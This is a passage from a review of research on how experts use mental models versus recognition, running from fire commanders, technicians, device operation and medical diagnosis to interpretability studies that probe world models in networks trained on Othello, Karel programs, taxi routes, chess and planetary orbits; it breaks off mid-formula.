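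The strongest evidence that experts rely on recognition comes from fire commanders. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1986) interviewed 26 experienced commanders about past incidents and identified 156 decision points. In over 80% of these, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. Fewer than 12% showed any sign of the commander comparing options side by side.

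The theory that came out of this work still includes an internal model. In Klein's (1993) account in *Decision Making in Action*, decision makers recognise a situation as typical, recognise a typical course of action, and then evaluate that action by simulating it mentally. To imagine what will happen when a crew opens a particular door, a commander needs some idea of how fire and buildings behave. This use of simulation to check an action suggested by recognition is close to Tenenbaum's description of how people judge actions. The interviews are better evidence for the recognition than for the simulation, but they are imperfect evidence for both because they relied on the commanders' memories. Someone who considered an alternative for two seconds before dismissing it may not remember having done so.

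### Reading a program before changing it

Software is unusual because the whole mechanism can be read. For *Mental Models and Software Maintenance*, Littman, Pinto and colleagues (1986) asked ten experienced programmers to add a feature to a Fortran program of about 250 lines that managed personnel records. Five read the program systematically, tracing how control and data passed between its parts, before they changed anything. The other five read only what they thought they needed. All five systematic readers produced a working change, and none of the others did.

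If reading strategy and success were unrelated, a split that clean would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers inferred that the systematic readers had learned how the parts interact when the program runs, while the others knew only the parts. That explains the failures well, but the programmers chose their own strategies, so the successful ones may just have been more thorough. The result also can't be applied directly to large systems, because no one reads a million-line program from beginning to end.

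Reverse engineers face a problem more like the agent's. They work out what a program does from its compiled form, usually without the source code or its author's help. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) had 16 of them walk through a program they had recently analysed, showing what they did and explaining why. Their work fell into three phases. They began with an overview of the program, including its text strings and the system functions it calls. Then they scanned the parts that looked relevant. Finally, they tested specific hypotheses with focused experiments, such as running a section in a debugger with chosen inputs. The results often sent them back to scanning.

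Recognition and modelling are hard to separate in reverse engineering. Reverse engineers spot familiar constants or loop shapes and guess at once what a function is for. They use those guesses to decide which parts to model in detail and which to leave alone, and they end up with a partial model fitted to the question they were asked. Hall and colleagues' warning about experts who know the answer also applies to the demonstrations, which probably made the process look tidier than it was because the participants already knew what they had found.

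### What thinking aloud leaves out

The method worked less well when Rasmussen moved from repairmen to operators starting up thermal power stations. The operators talked about the condition of the plant and their current task, but they gave few instrument readings and hardly mentioned planning. They described their reasoning in detail only when something unfamiliar came up. Rasmussen thought this was probably because practised operators rely on processes they can't put into words, though it may just be difficult to keep talking for hours.

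If he is right, protocols exaggerate the share of deliberate reasoning, because a minute of thought produces a paragraph of transcript while an instant recognition produces a word or nothing. Professional pride adds to this bias, since few physicians want to tell a researcher that they diagnosed a patient just by resemblance to one they saw last week.

But people can also use a mental model without mentioning it. Rasmussen credited operators with a "process feel", an unconscious model of how the plant behaves over time, which alerts them when events depart from its predictions. A large store of familiar patterns would also alert them when something didn't fit. We can't tell these two explanations apart from a verbal protocol or from ordinary good performance, just as opening the lock is poor evidence of knowing its rule. We would need to observe people in situations where the model and the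 patterns lead to different predictions, which arise only by chance in ordinary work.

Forty protocols are enough to show that skilled technicians can diagnose faults without much reasoning about function. They can't establish how often technicians do so, especially as the researchers chose the tasks. Technicians will rely more on routine in everyday repairs than in problems designed to exercise expert knowledge.

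### When experts turn to structure

There is no general estimate, across occupations, of how often experts reason about structure. The 80% figure for fire commanders is the closest, but it concerns decisions about what to do, not the search for a hidden cause. The studies do support the claim that reasoning about structure depends on the circumstances. Technicians measured when they could do so freely, and reasoned when measuring was dangerous or when the problem was on paper and they could not measure. Altering a circuit or a program required more understanding than restoring one to its normal state. The power station operators began to reason aloud when the situation became unfamiliar.

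Experts can't be relied on to make that last switch. In his 1969 report, Rasmussen also reviewed 29 serious accidents at reactors, chemical plants and laboratories that handled radioactive material. Most began during non-routine operations, such as experiments and maintenance. He judged that in nearly all of them the operators could have responded correctly if they had known what state the system was in. The reactor operators typically distrusted readings that indicated a rare but dangerous condition. So in the unfamiliar situations where a model would help most, experts may still treat the system as if it were in a familiar state. Experiments on expert error can test this tendency more directly.

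How much of the skill is recognition depends on what one counts. During a topographic search, a technician may recognise thirty waveforms as normal or abnormal and consult one simple map. Nearly every act is recognition, but the technician could not locate the fault from those thirty judgements without the map. Novices seem to lack the map more than the ability to perform each act. Hall and colleagues cite several studies in which skilled and unskilled technicians performed about equally well on basic operations tested in isolation, but the skilled technicians did better when they had to decide which operation to carry out next.

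## Experiments on what people know about the devices and diseases they deal with

In ordinary work, understanding a system and having seen many like it usually go together, but experimenters can separate them. They can teach two groups the same procedures and explain how the system works to only one, or present a case that resembles a familiar one but has a different cause. Most of these experiments use small systems, and many use students, so they are better evidence about what a structural model does for a person than about how often working experts rely on one.

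### A panel with something behind it

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) built a control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four lights. They taught 40 people ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, two for normal operation and eight for when something had failed.

Half the participants learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a description, borrowed from *Star Trek*, of what was behind the panel. In this description, power flows from the starship through an energy booster into two accumulators. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's button fires the phasers. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if the component is working and receiving energy, while the secondary accumulator has no light.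 Participants who studied the description had to get every question right in a quiz on it before they could start on the procedures, which the experimenters taught to both groups in the same way.

| | Told how the device works | Rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
| Correct over all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Available short cuts taken after a week | 48% | 16% |
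| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 s | 20.1 s |

The saving in learning time came mostly from a few of the ten procedures, and on seven of them the groups' times did not differ reliably. The largest differences were on the first two procedures in which one accumulator fails and the other still works. The rote group needed about 390 and 380 seconds to learn these, and the model group 183 and 137. Trying the other accumulator is an obvious step for someone who knows that there are two, but for anyone else it is part of an arbitrary sequence of eight actions. Studying the explanation took 19 minutes on average and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so anyone who only wanted to learn them once would have finished sooner without it.

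People who had learned the model did not always use it. In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light is on but its button does nothing. Because the light is on, the booster and the main accumulator must both work, so the phaser bank must be dead and the other accumulator can't help. A week after training, only two of 18 people in the model group handled this correctly, compared with four of 19 in the rote group. Most people in both groups tried the other accumulator anyway, apparently because they had merged the malfunction procedures into a single habit. The model group also gave up too early more often. Over all the tests, they failed to press the first firing button about 49 times, compared with about 15 for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model can worsen some aspects of performance.

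In a second experiment, they gave ten students no procedures and asked them to work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud. The five in the model group, who had studied the description, took 7.4 actions on average to first make the light flash, by a route that requires at least seven. Four of the five in the rote group found a different route first, and took an average of 26 actions where five would have been enough. When the experimenters introduced faults, the model group needed about nine actions per fault on the first run, and the rote group needed 23. In that run, 85% of the model group's button presses made sense given how the device works, compared with 43% of the rote group's.

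The students without the description searched from left to right or tried combinations. All five complained that the device seemed unreliable or arbitrary, and three suspected the experimenter of tricking them. But they also worked out rules, such as "If SP down, nothing will work" (SP was the power switch), and each stated about five correct ones. By their third run they needed as few actions as the model group did on its second. So in this small system people could build a usable partial model from queries alone, and the explanation mainly saved the model group the search.

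Kieras and Bovair argued that an explanation helps only if it lets people infer what to do, and that a shallow one can do this as well as a deep one. Their explanation fits that view, since it describes a machine that doesn't exist and leaves out how its components work. Kieras's follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, found that information about the system's overall function and underlying principles was not important. Kieras wrote a program that infers each step from the device's structure, and used the amount of inference each step requires to predict how long people would pause before it. The pauses supported the predictions, which is better evidence that people were reasoning from the structure than a higher score would be.

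### Knowing why symptoms go together

A physician can learn a disease as a list of symptoms or as a process that produces them. For example, damage to the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to a muscle explains why the muscle is weak, wastes away and has fading reflexes. Woods, Brooks and Norman taught 36 undergraduates four disorders of the nerves and muscles. One group learned the mechanisms, and the other learned how likely each symptom is in each disorder. Immediately afterwards, the groups diagnosed test cases equally well. A week later, the mechanism group still got 52% right, but the probability group had fallen to 43%.

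Woods, Brooks and Norman (2007) found a similar advantage for students who had learned diseases with a causal explanation. Over a week, these students kept up their performance better than students who had learned without one, with 89% correct compared with 78%. A further experiment indicated that students relied more on the causal information after a delay than at first.

The timing suggests that the students did not need the mechanism while they remembered the list well, and that they used it later to rebuild partly forgotten connections between symptoms and diseases. Used this way, the mechanism helps students recognize a disease by restoring the pattern of symptoms they had memorized, so their later success does not prove that they reasoned through the physiology of each case.

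Results on harder cases are more difficult to explain by memory alone. Woods, Brooks and Norman taught novices a set of artificial diseases, either through causal mechanisms or as lists of features. They then described some patients in unfamiliar terms and gave others irrelevant findings. The mechanism group did better on both kinds of case right after training, and still did on the unfamiliar wording a week later. Knowing what is going wrong in the body gives a student some way, beyond matching words to a list, to decide whether a new phrase describes an effect of the disease and which findings don't belong.

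The participants were beginners who knew a handful of diseases and had seen almost no patients. Knowing the mechanism probably helped them more than it would help experienced physicians, who can compare a new case with many earlier ones.

### The pull of one earlier case

In one intuitive account of medical expertise, physicians gradually learn which signs characterise each disease and which distinguish it from others. Norman, Brooks and colleagues, in *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, call this the independent cues interpretation. It implies that a physician's diagnosis depends on general knowledge of the disease, so having seen one particular patient beforehand should make little difference.

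In *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) showed cases of skin disease to general practitioners and medical residents (doctors still in specialist training), and later asked them to diagnose new cases. Some new cases closely resembled one they had already seen, while others were examples of the same disease but looked different. The participants diagnosed the similar cases better. If the earlier case had merely brought the disease to mind, both kinds should have benefited equally. Forgetting the disease's name can't explain the difference either, because the participants chose from a list that always included the correct diagnosis.

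The effect was still there after two weeks, and it was about the same whether participants gave a quick first impression or had to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing. So a physician can deliberate at length and still be swayed by one remembered patient, which matters for the verbal protocols discussed earlier.

Learning explicit rules doesn't remove the influence of examples either. In *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988) taught rules for diagnosing skin disorders and found that the particular examples they used substantially affected later accuracy. In a review, *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, Norman and Brooks estimate that similarity to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology.

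Experts' mistakes are consistent with this. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that typical slides of skin disease accounted for a constant proportion of diagnostic errors at all the higher levels of expertise. Experts still made mistakes on slides that residents found relatively easy. If expertise consisted of mastering complex rules, experts should eventually stop making those mistakes. Norman and colleagues attribute the errors to confusion with similar past examples.

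Dermatology suits recognition because the evidence is on the skin and a physician can see most of it at a glance. A disease that shows only in a series of laboratory results gives a physician less to recognise. Even in dermatology, people can shift between methods. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training used both analysis and similarity. The students did better with a strategy based on similarity, especially when the cases were atypical, while residents did better with an analytic one. One would expect the reverse if beginners needed rules and experts needed only their memories. Perhaps analysis helps only people who know enough to do it well, though 12 students is a small sample.

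### Familiar symptoms with the wrong fault

Resemblance to an earlier case helps when the cause is the same. In *Expert error in trouble-shooting*, Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo (1999) gave experts and novices a faulty electronic circuit to see what effect resemblance has when the cause is different. They suspected that the experts' knowledge might hinder them, and that novices might find the fault with fewer tests and without fixating on a wrong idea. The novices performed better, though the researchers called the study exploratory and stated the finding cautiously.

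*Expert error. The case of trouble-shooting in electronics* (Besnard, 2000) reports that expert electronics troubleshooters, faced with an unusual combination of symptoms, took actions unrelated to the actual fault. Besnard traces these errors to rules that link a symptom to its usual fault. Besnard and Cacitti (2001), in *Troubleshooting in Mechanics*, found the same kind of error among expert mechanics. They describe the mechanics as automatically matching symptoms to procedures, a strategy that usually works well but may miss an atypical fault. Such matching is the simplest form of symptomatic search, and the opposite of what Rasmussen's technicians mostly did. His technicians were not specialists in the instruments they repaired, so they may have had fewer symptom-fault pairs to rely on.

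The experts' method could still be a good one. Suppose a symptom comes from part A in 95 cases out of 100 and from somewhere else in the other five. An expert checks A first and, if that is wrong, needs ten more checks to find the fault because he tries related ideas first. A novice traces the circuit and always needs four checks. The novice is faster on the rare faults, but over all 100 cases the expert makes 150 checks and the novice 400. An experiment that presents only the rare fault shows what kind of knowledge the expert was using, but it is misleading about how well that knowledge works from day to day.

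The experts may have had a model of the circuit but not used it because the symptom already seemed to have an explanation. Most of the model group in Kieras and Bovair's first experiment made a similar mistake when they tried the second accumulator, although they had passed a quiz on a model that ruled it out.

### The sugar factory

A person who meets a completely new system has no symptom-fault pairs to follow. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied how people learn to control such a system and how much they can say about it afterwards. In their best-known task, participants run a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce. The output at time *t* is

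*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁,

where *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* the output in thousands of tons. Both run from 1 to 12, and the program cuts off any result outside that range. On about two-thirds of trials it also shifts the output up or down by one. Participants see the output but not the equation.

The factory is confusing because its output depends partly on its previous output. If it produced 6,000 tons last time and the manager hires 900 workers, output rises to 12,000. If the manager hires 900 again, it falls back to 6,000, apart from the random shifts. The same action can raise or lower output, so there is no fixed relationship between workers and sugar.

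In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked aloud as they worked. Talking aloud without the instruction had no effect. People who controlled the systems better also tended to give worse answers. Many psychologists took these results as evidence for two kinds of learning, one deliberate and reportable, the other a passive accumulation of what goes with what.

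Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, proposed a simpler reason for the last of these findings. They described the factory as a machine with 12 states and 12 possible inputs, which makes 144 transitions. Someone who keeps the output near its target sees the same few transitions repeatedly, while a poor controller sees more of them. The written questions were about what would follow from a given output and workforce, and were drawn from all 144 transitions. Good controllers might answer badly simply because they had seen fewer of these transitions.

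To test this, they had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 trials, with a target of 9,000 tons. In the second block, students who met more distinct transitions spent fewer trials on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about transitions they had met and 39% of the others. But the correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Berry and Broadbent's own evidence on this point had also been weak. Nine of their ten correlations were negative, but only one was reliably negative by itself.

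Buchner and colleagues suspected that a few students who were good at both tasks, or bad at both, were hiding a negative correlation between control and answers. A statistical procedure separated ten such students from the other 28, among whom the correlation was −0.73. That figure is not very persuasive, because the procedure sorted the students by those same two scores. The number of transitions students met is better evidence, because the procedure didn't use it and it was related to both scores as predicted.

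Their second experiment only partly supported the explanation. One group of students had the same target in all three blocks, and another had a new target each time. The second group met more transitions, as intended (39.5 on average, compared with 31.1), so they should have answered more questions correctly, but they answered fewer (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7). They also did worse on transitions they had met than on ones they hadn't. They had learned that hiring the minimum or maximum workforce gives the minimum or maximum output, whatever happened before. This rule is a fragment of a model that let them predict outcomes they had never seen, and a count of remembered transitions would not detect it.

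Researchers continued to disagree about whether people can report what they know about the factory. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed the methods and evidence, concluded that people can consciously access this knowledge, and found little support for the strong separation that earlier researchers had claimed. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit synthesis*, defended the idea of two kinds of learning but defined it more carefully. On their account, people can acquire knowledge without automatically representing it *as* knowledge, so they have to infer that they have it. They also argued that such knowledge is partly abstract and not just a store of remembered cases.

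It seems safest to conclude that people can control the factory to some extent before they can describe it, and that poor answers on a questionnaire do not prove that they have no knowledge they could report. Buchner and colleagues add that someone who learned the equation should do well on both tasks, so people with enough experience may be able to both control the factory and describe it. Until then, moderate success at control can come from remembering what worked, from a partial rule, or from both.

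### Finding out what a key does

The factory's managers had to hit a target from the first trial, which left them little freedom to explore. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar made discovery the task. They taught 20 university students to program a toy robot tank called BigTrak with keys for moving, turning and firing. Then they pointed out a key marked RPT, which takes a number, and asked the students to find out what it did by writing and running programs while thinking aloud.

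RPT followed by *N* repeats the last *N* steps of the program once. Most students first thought *N* was the number of times to repeat either the whole program or the last step. Only some programs can distinguish these rules. In the table, A, B and C are steps such as "forward 2".

| Program | Repeat everything *N* times | Repeat the last step *N* times | Repeat the last *N* steps once (correct) |
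|---|---|---|---|
| A, RPT 1 | A A | A A | A A |
| A B C, RPT 2 | A B C A B C A B C | A B C C C | A B C B C |

The first program gives the same result under every rule, so running it teaches the student almost nothing. A single run of the second shows which rule is correct, if the student can follow what the robot is doing. Students found it hard to stop treating *N* as a count and start treating it as a way of selecting part of the program. They often kept a hypothesis after an experiment had contradicted it.

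Nineteen of the 20 students eventually found the rule. Klahr and Dunbar divided the students by how they approached it. Seven, whom they called Theorists, thought of the right kind of rule by searching their memories and then tested it. The other 13, the Experimenters, thought of it only after watching what their programs did, and they ran many of those programs without a hypothesis in mind. The Theorists needed about half as much time and half as many experiments. That comparison alone doesn't show that thinking of hypotheses first is the better method, because the students weren't assigned to a method and the Theorists may just have been quicker thinkers. But when Klahr and Dunbar had another group list possible rules before using the robot, that group also found the rule considerably faster.

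Almost all these students built a structural model of the key in well under an hour. They had an advantage over the sugar factory's managers because the robot behaved the same way every time and the students had no other goal to pursue. They also already understood the rest of the machine.

### Overrated understanding

People are poor judges of whether they have a model of how something works. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, including those of the graduate students in the first study. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

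Rozenblit and Keil ran the same test on other kinds of knowledge, and people's ratings of how well they knew the plot of a film or the steps of a procedure did not fall in the same way. This is evidence against explaining the drop for devices by politeness or the discomfort of any hard writing task. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they can see when they look at a device for knowledge they have in their heads.

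These ratings measure confidence, so they can't show how much anyone knew about a zip to begin with. But they cast doubt on a common kind of evidence about experts. An engineer who says that good engineers have clear mental models is reporting the same kind of impression as the first rating. Rozenblit and Keil's participants were not rating devices they repaired for a living. A specialist's impression may be more accurate than theirs, but it is untested until someone asks the specialist for an explanation.

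### When knowing the structure pays

Kieras and Bovair expected a model to be useful mainly when a person has no procedure that fits the situation, for instance because the device is new, a part has failed, the goal has changed or the person has forgotten the steps. Otherwise they expected it to add little. For example, almost anyone can make a telephone call, though very few people know how the network connects it. They also noted that studying experts can be misleading, because experts usually have both a good model and many procedures. An observer may assume that the procedures depend on the model, even though the expert now consults the model only in special circumstances.

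However, it is unclear how much people rely on stored procedures to operate everyday devices. In *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions*, Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair looked for stereotyped sequences of actions in people who operated a device without reading instructions. They found only weak evidence of them, and concluded that even experts work out how to operate ordinary devices as they go.

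How much a model helps also depends on its form. People could read almost directly from the diagram of the phaser bank which control to use next. People who know how the sugar factory works still have to do a calculation on every trial, and a random error is added to the result. This may be why instruction helped Berry and Broadbent's participants only when they also talked through what they were doing.

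Even a usable model doesn't help someone who doesn't realise they need it. The faults that defeated Besnard's experts looked familiar, so nothing prompted them to stop matching and start tracing the circuit. *The most experienced people can be too sure of themselves* (Besnard, 2015) points out that experts also get the difficult and partly unknown situations that no one else can handle. One example is the test pilots who flew the first supersonic aircraft in the 1950s. Their experience came from slower planes, and they had to discover in flight which parts of it no longer applied.

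## Reading the internal states of models trained on games, maps and programs

Researchers who study a neural network can record all its activations, change some of them and run the network again, whereas psychologists have to infer what a technician or a student has in mind from actions and remarks. In the best-known attempts to find a world model this way, researchers trained a small network to continue the records of a single system, such as a board game, then looked for the system's state in the network's activations. Most of this work was done from 2022 to 2024 and is now dated, because the networks were tiny by present standards and could do nothing but continue those records. It still provides the clearest cases, because the researchers knew the system's true state at every step.

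### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, so the colour of the disc on a square depends on much of the game so far. A list of moves doesn't show the board directly, just as a list of button presses doesn't directly show whether the lock's count is odd.

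Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and each game was a sentence. The network, called Othello-GPT, had no information about the rules or about which squares are neighbours. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93% before training. Memory of whole games can't explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, and a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

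They then trained probes to read each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Such probes might compute part of the board themselves, but they got about 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so the network's training must have added most of the information they were reading.

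To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. To change square E6 from white to black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read E6 as black and the other squares as before. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because after a single edit the next layer tended to restore the original colour from information they had not changed. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions.

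The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. The network can't have handled these boards by matching them to a game that led to the same board. But an impossible board can still consist of rows of discs that occur in legal games, so this result does not rule out that the network matched those smaller patterns.

### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes was puzzling because a network's layers mostly multiply and add, so one would expect it to store anything it uses in a form that a weighted sum can read. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, traced the problem to the labels, which marked discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The network therefore represents discs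 as "mine" and "yours". One neuron, for example, became active when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colours were reversed on even-numbered moves. The direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next, so a linear probe trained to find black discs gets contradictory examples.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) measured how much the labels affect accuracy. Always guessing the most likely colour for each square at that point in a game is about 62% accurate.

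| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, lowest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

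This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. It also shows that a probe may fail because its labels were poorly chosen, which is a bigger concern for systems whose states nobody has catalogued. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the finding to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

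### A robot in a grid

Programs offer a similar test, because running one produces a series of states that its text does not show. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles, picking up and putting down markers. They trained a network on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training example began with five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program itself. The network learned to predict the commands without seeing the grids in between. Probes could still extract these intermediate grids from its activations, and became more accurate as training went on.

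The activations also encode the program's commands, so the probe might have worked out the grids by running the program itself. Jin and Rinard therefore gave the commands different meanings, as if "turn left" moved the robot forward, and trained a second probe to read from the same activations the grids that the same programs would pass through under the new meanings. If the first probe had been doing its own interpreting, the second should have learned about as easily. It did worse, so the activations must have contained something about what the commands really do. This is a better control than an untrained network, because the information about the commands stays the same and only their meaning changes. The control does not test whether the network uses the grids when it chooses the next command.

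### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has to work out each board from the whole list of moves in a few parallel steps. It can't update the board after each move, as a person following the game would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take one layer per move, up to 60, and the network has eight. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeds even on a version with a single layer, which can't replay a game.

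Researchers who traced parts of this computation in 2024 found many small rules, each tied to a particular part of the board. For example, one neuron roughly implements the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards 'yours'". It does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It also makes mistakes, such as when B4 already belonged to the player who just moved to A4, but later layers usually correct them. Other neurons detect arrangements that make one particular move legal, and some respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The researchers thought the network probably has only this collection of rules, but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact procedure.

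It is debatable whether this counts against a world model. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if it performed them all at once, it would look much like the neurons of Othello-GPT. But the program applies the same instruction to every part of the board, so a mistake in that instruction would show up everywhere. The network learned its rules separately for each part of the board, so one rule can be wrong or missing without affecting the rest.

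The network also doesn't always work out legal moves from its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then, filled squares outnumber empty ones and it is increasingly likely that every empty square is a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the internal board at this stage still changed the predictions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board and the cues.

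### Legal turns on an impossible map

If a network's knowledge is a collection of local rules, the rules may be right nearly everywhere and still be inconsistent with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed their 2024 study of Manhattan taxi routes to detect this. Their method checks whether a network treats one state as two or two states as one, the errors described earlier with the lock.

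For example, a taxi might start at the south-west corner of a town whose nine junctions form a three-by-three grid. "East, north" and "north, east" both take it to the central junction, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. "East, east" takes it to the eastern edge, where it can't go further east. A network that allows the same continuations there as at the centre has failed to distinguish the two junctions. The researchers count a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above a chosen threshold.

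In a larger town, most junctions offer the same four turns, so naming a legal turn is as easy as naming an open column in the tall version of Connect Four. Testing whether the network distinguishes two such junctions requires a sequence of turns long enough to run off the edge of town from one junction but not from the other.

The networks trained on Manhattan routes almost always named legal turns but did badly on these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes included streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others. This probably explains why blocking a few streets hurt the networks' performance so much. Detours lead to sequences of turns that are rare in the training data, where a correct map is most useful.

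### Forcing illegal chess moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such gaps directly. They trained 24 chess networks with 86 million weights each, using six collections of games and four training methods. They call a network sound if its top prediction is legal after *every* legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample disproves soundness. The networks with the most training data looked close to sound on ordinary test games, where 99.75% to 99.98% of their moves were legal.

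To look for illegal moves by each network, a program played White against it. The program always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the networks always played legally. The one trained by ordinary next-move prediction on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this program, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

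A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust when games started from openings in its training data, with the attack succeeding in fewer than 40% of them. When the researchers instead began with 30 random moves by each player, the attack succeeded in 86%. The network had learned to make sensible moves, as human players do, which kept it in familiar positions until something forced it into unfamiliar ones. Many networks also became unreliable soon after a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so a network that relied on the position alone should have had no trouble.

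In another attack, White chose moves that made a linear probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. Against the networks trained on random games, this forced fewer illegal moves than random play did. When the attack did force an illegal move, the board decoded from the network's activations usually showed that the move was illegal, so the network made the mistake even though its activations contained the information needed to avoid it. In the ordinarily trained networks with the three largest datasets, only 14% to 19% of the forced illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. Training a network to predict both the board and the next move had almost no effect on its soundness.

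Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little or no causal role in most of these networks. Their evidence is not directly comparable with the Othello experiments, which seem to contradict this conclusion. The chess probes read the last layer, where a network may have finished using the board and be computing its output. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues edited activations from the middle layers onwards and saw the predictions change. Balogh and Jelasity relied on attacks and on the finding that changes that would improve the probe's reading are almost unrelated to those that would improve the next move. A chess network may use the board in its middle layers, with other cues sometimes outweighing it.

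### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A world model should also be useful for questions other than the one a network was trained on. Vafa and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a test they call an inductive bias probe. It measures how a network generalises when it learns something new from a few examples and, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't use the network's activations.

Suppose a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting at the left end, and a network has learned to continue records of the counter's moves. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" leave the counter on the same square. The researchers give each square an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and train the network a little further on a few sequences labelled by their final square. For example, they might train it on "right" with the label 1, then check which label it gives to "right, right, left". Because a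 single answer could be luck, they repeat this with many random labellings. A network that generalises by position will consistently give the same label to sequences that end on the same square, and often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares.

They score each of these two properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on the five-square row scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart, although every move it predicted was legal. Some other network designs did considerably better. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, while one with no training on games scored 0.71. For telling boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. The trained network tended to lump together different boards that allow the same next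 moves. Networks that scored better on the two properties were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as saying which colour has more discs.

The most striking case is planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

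*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

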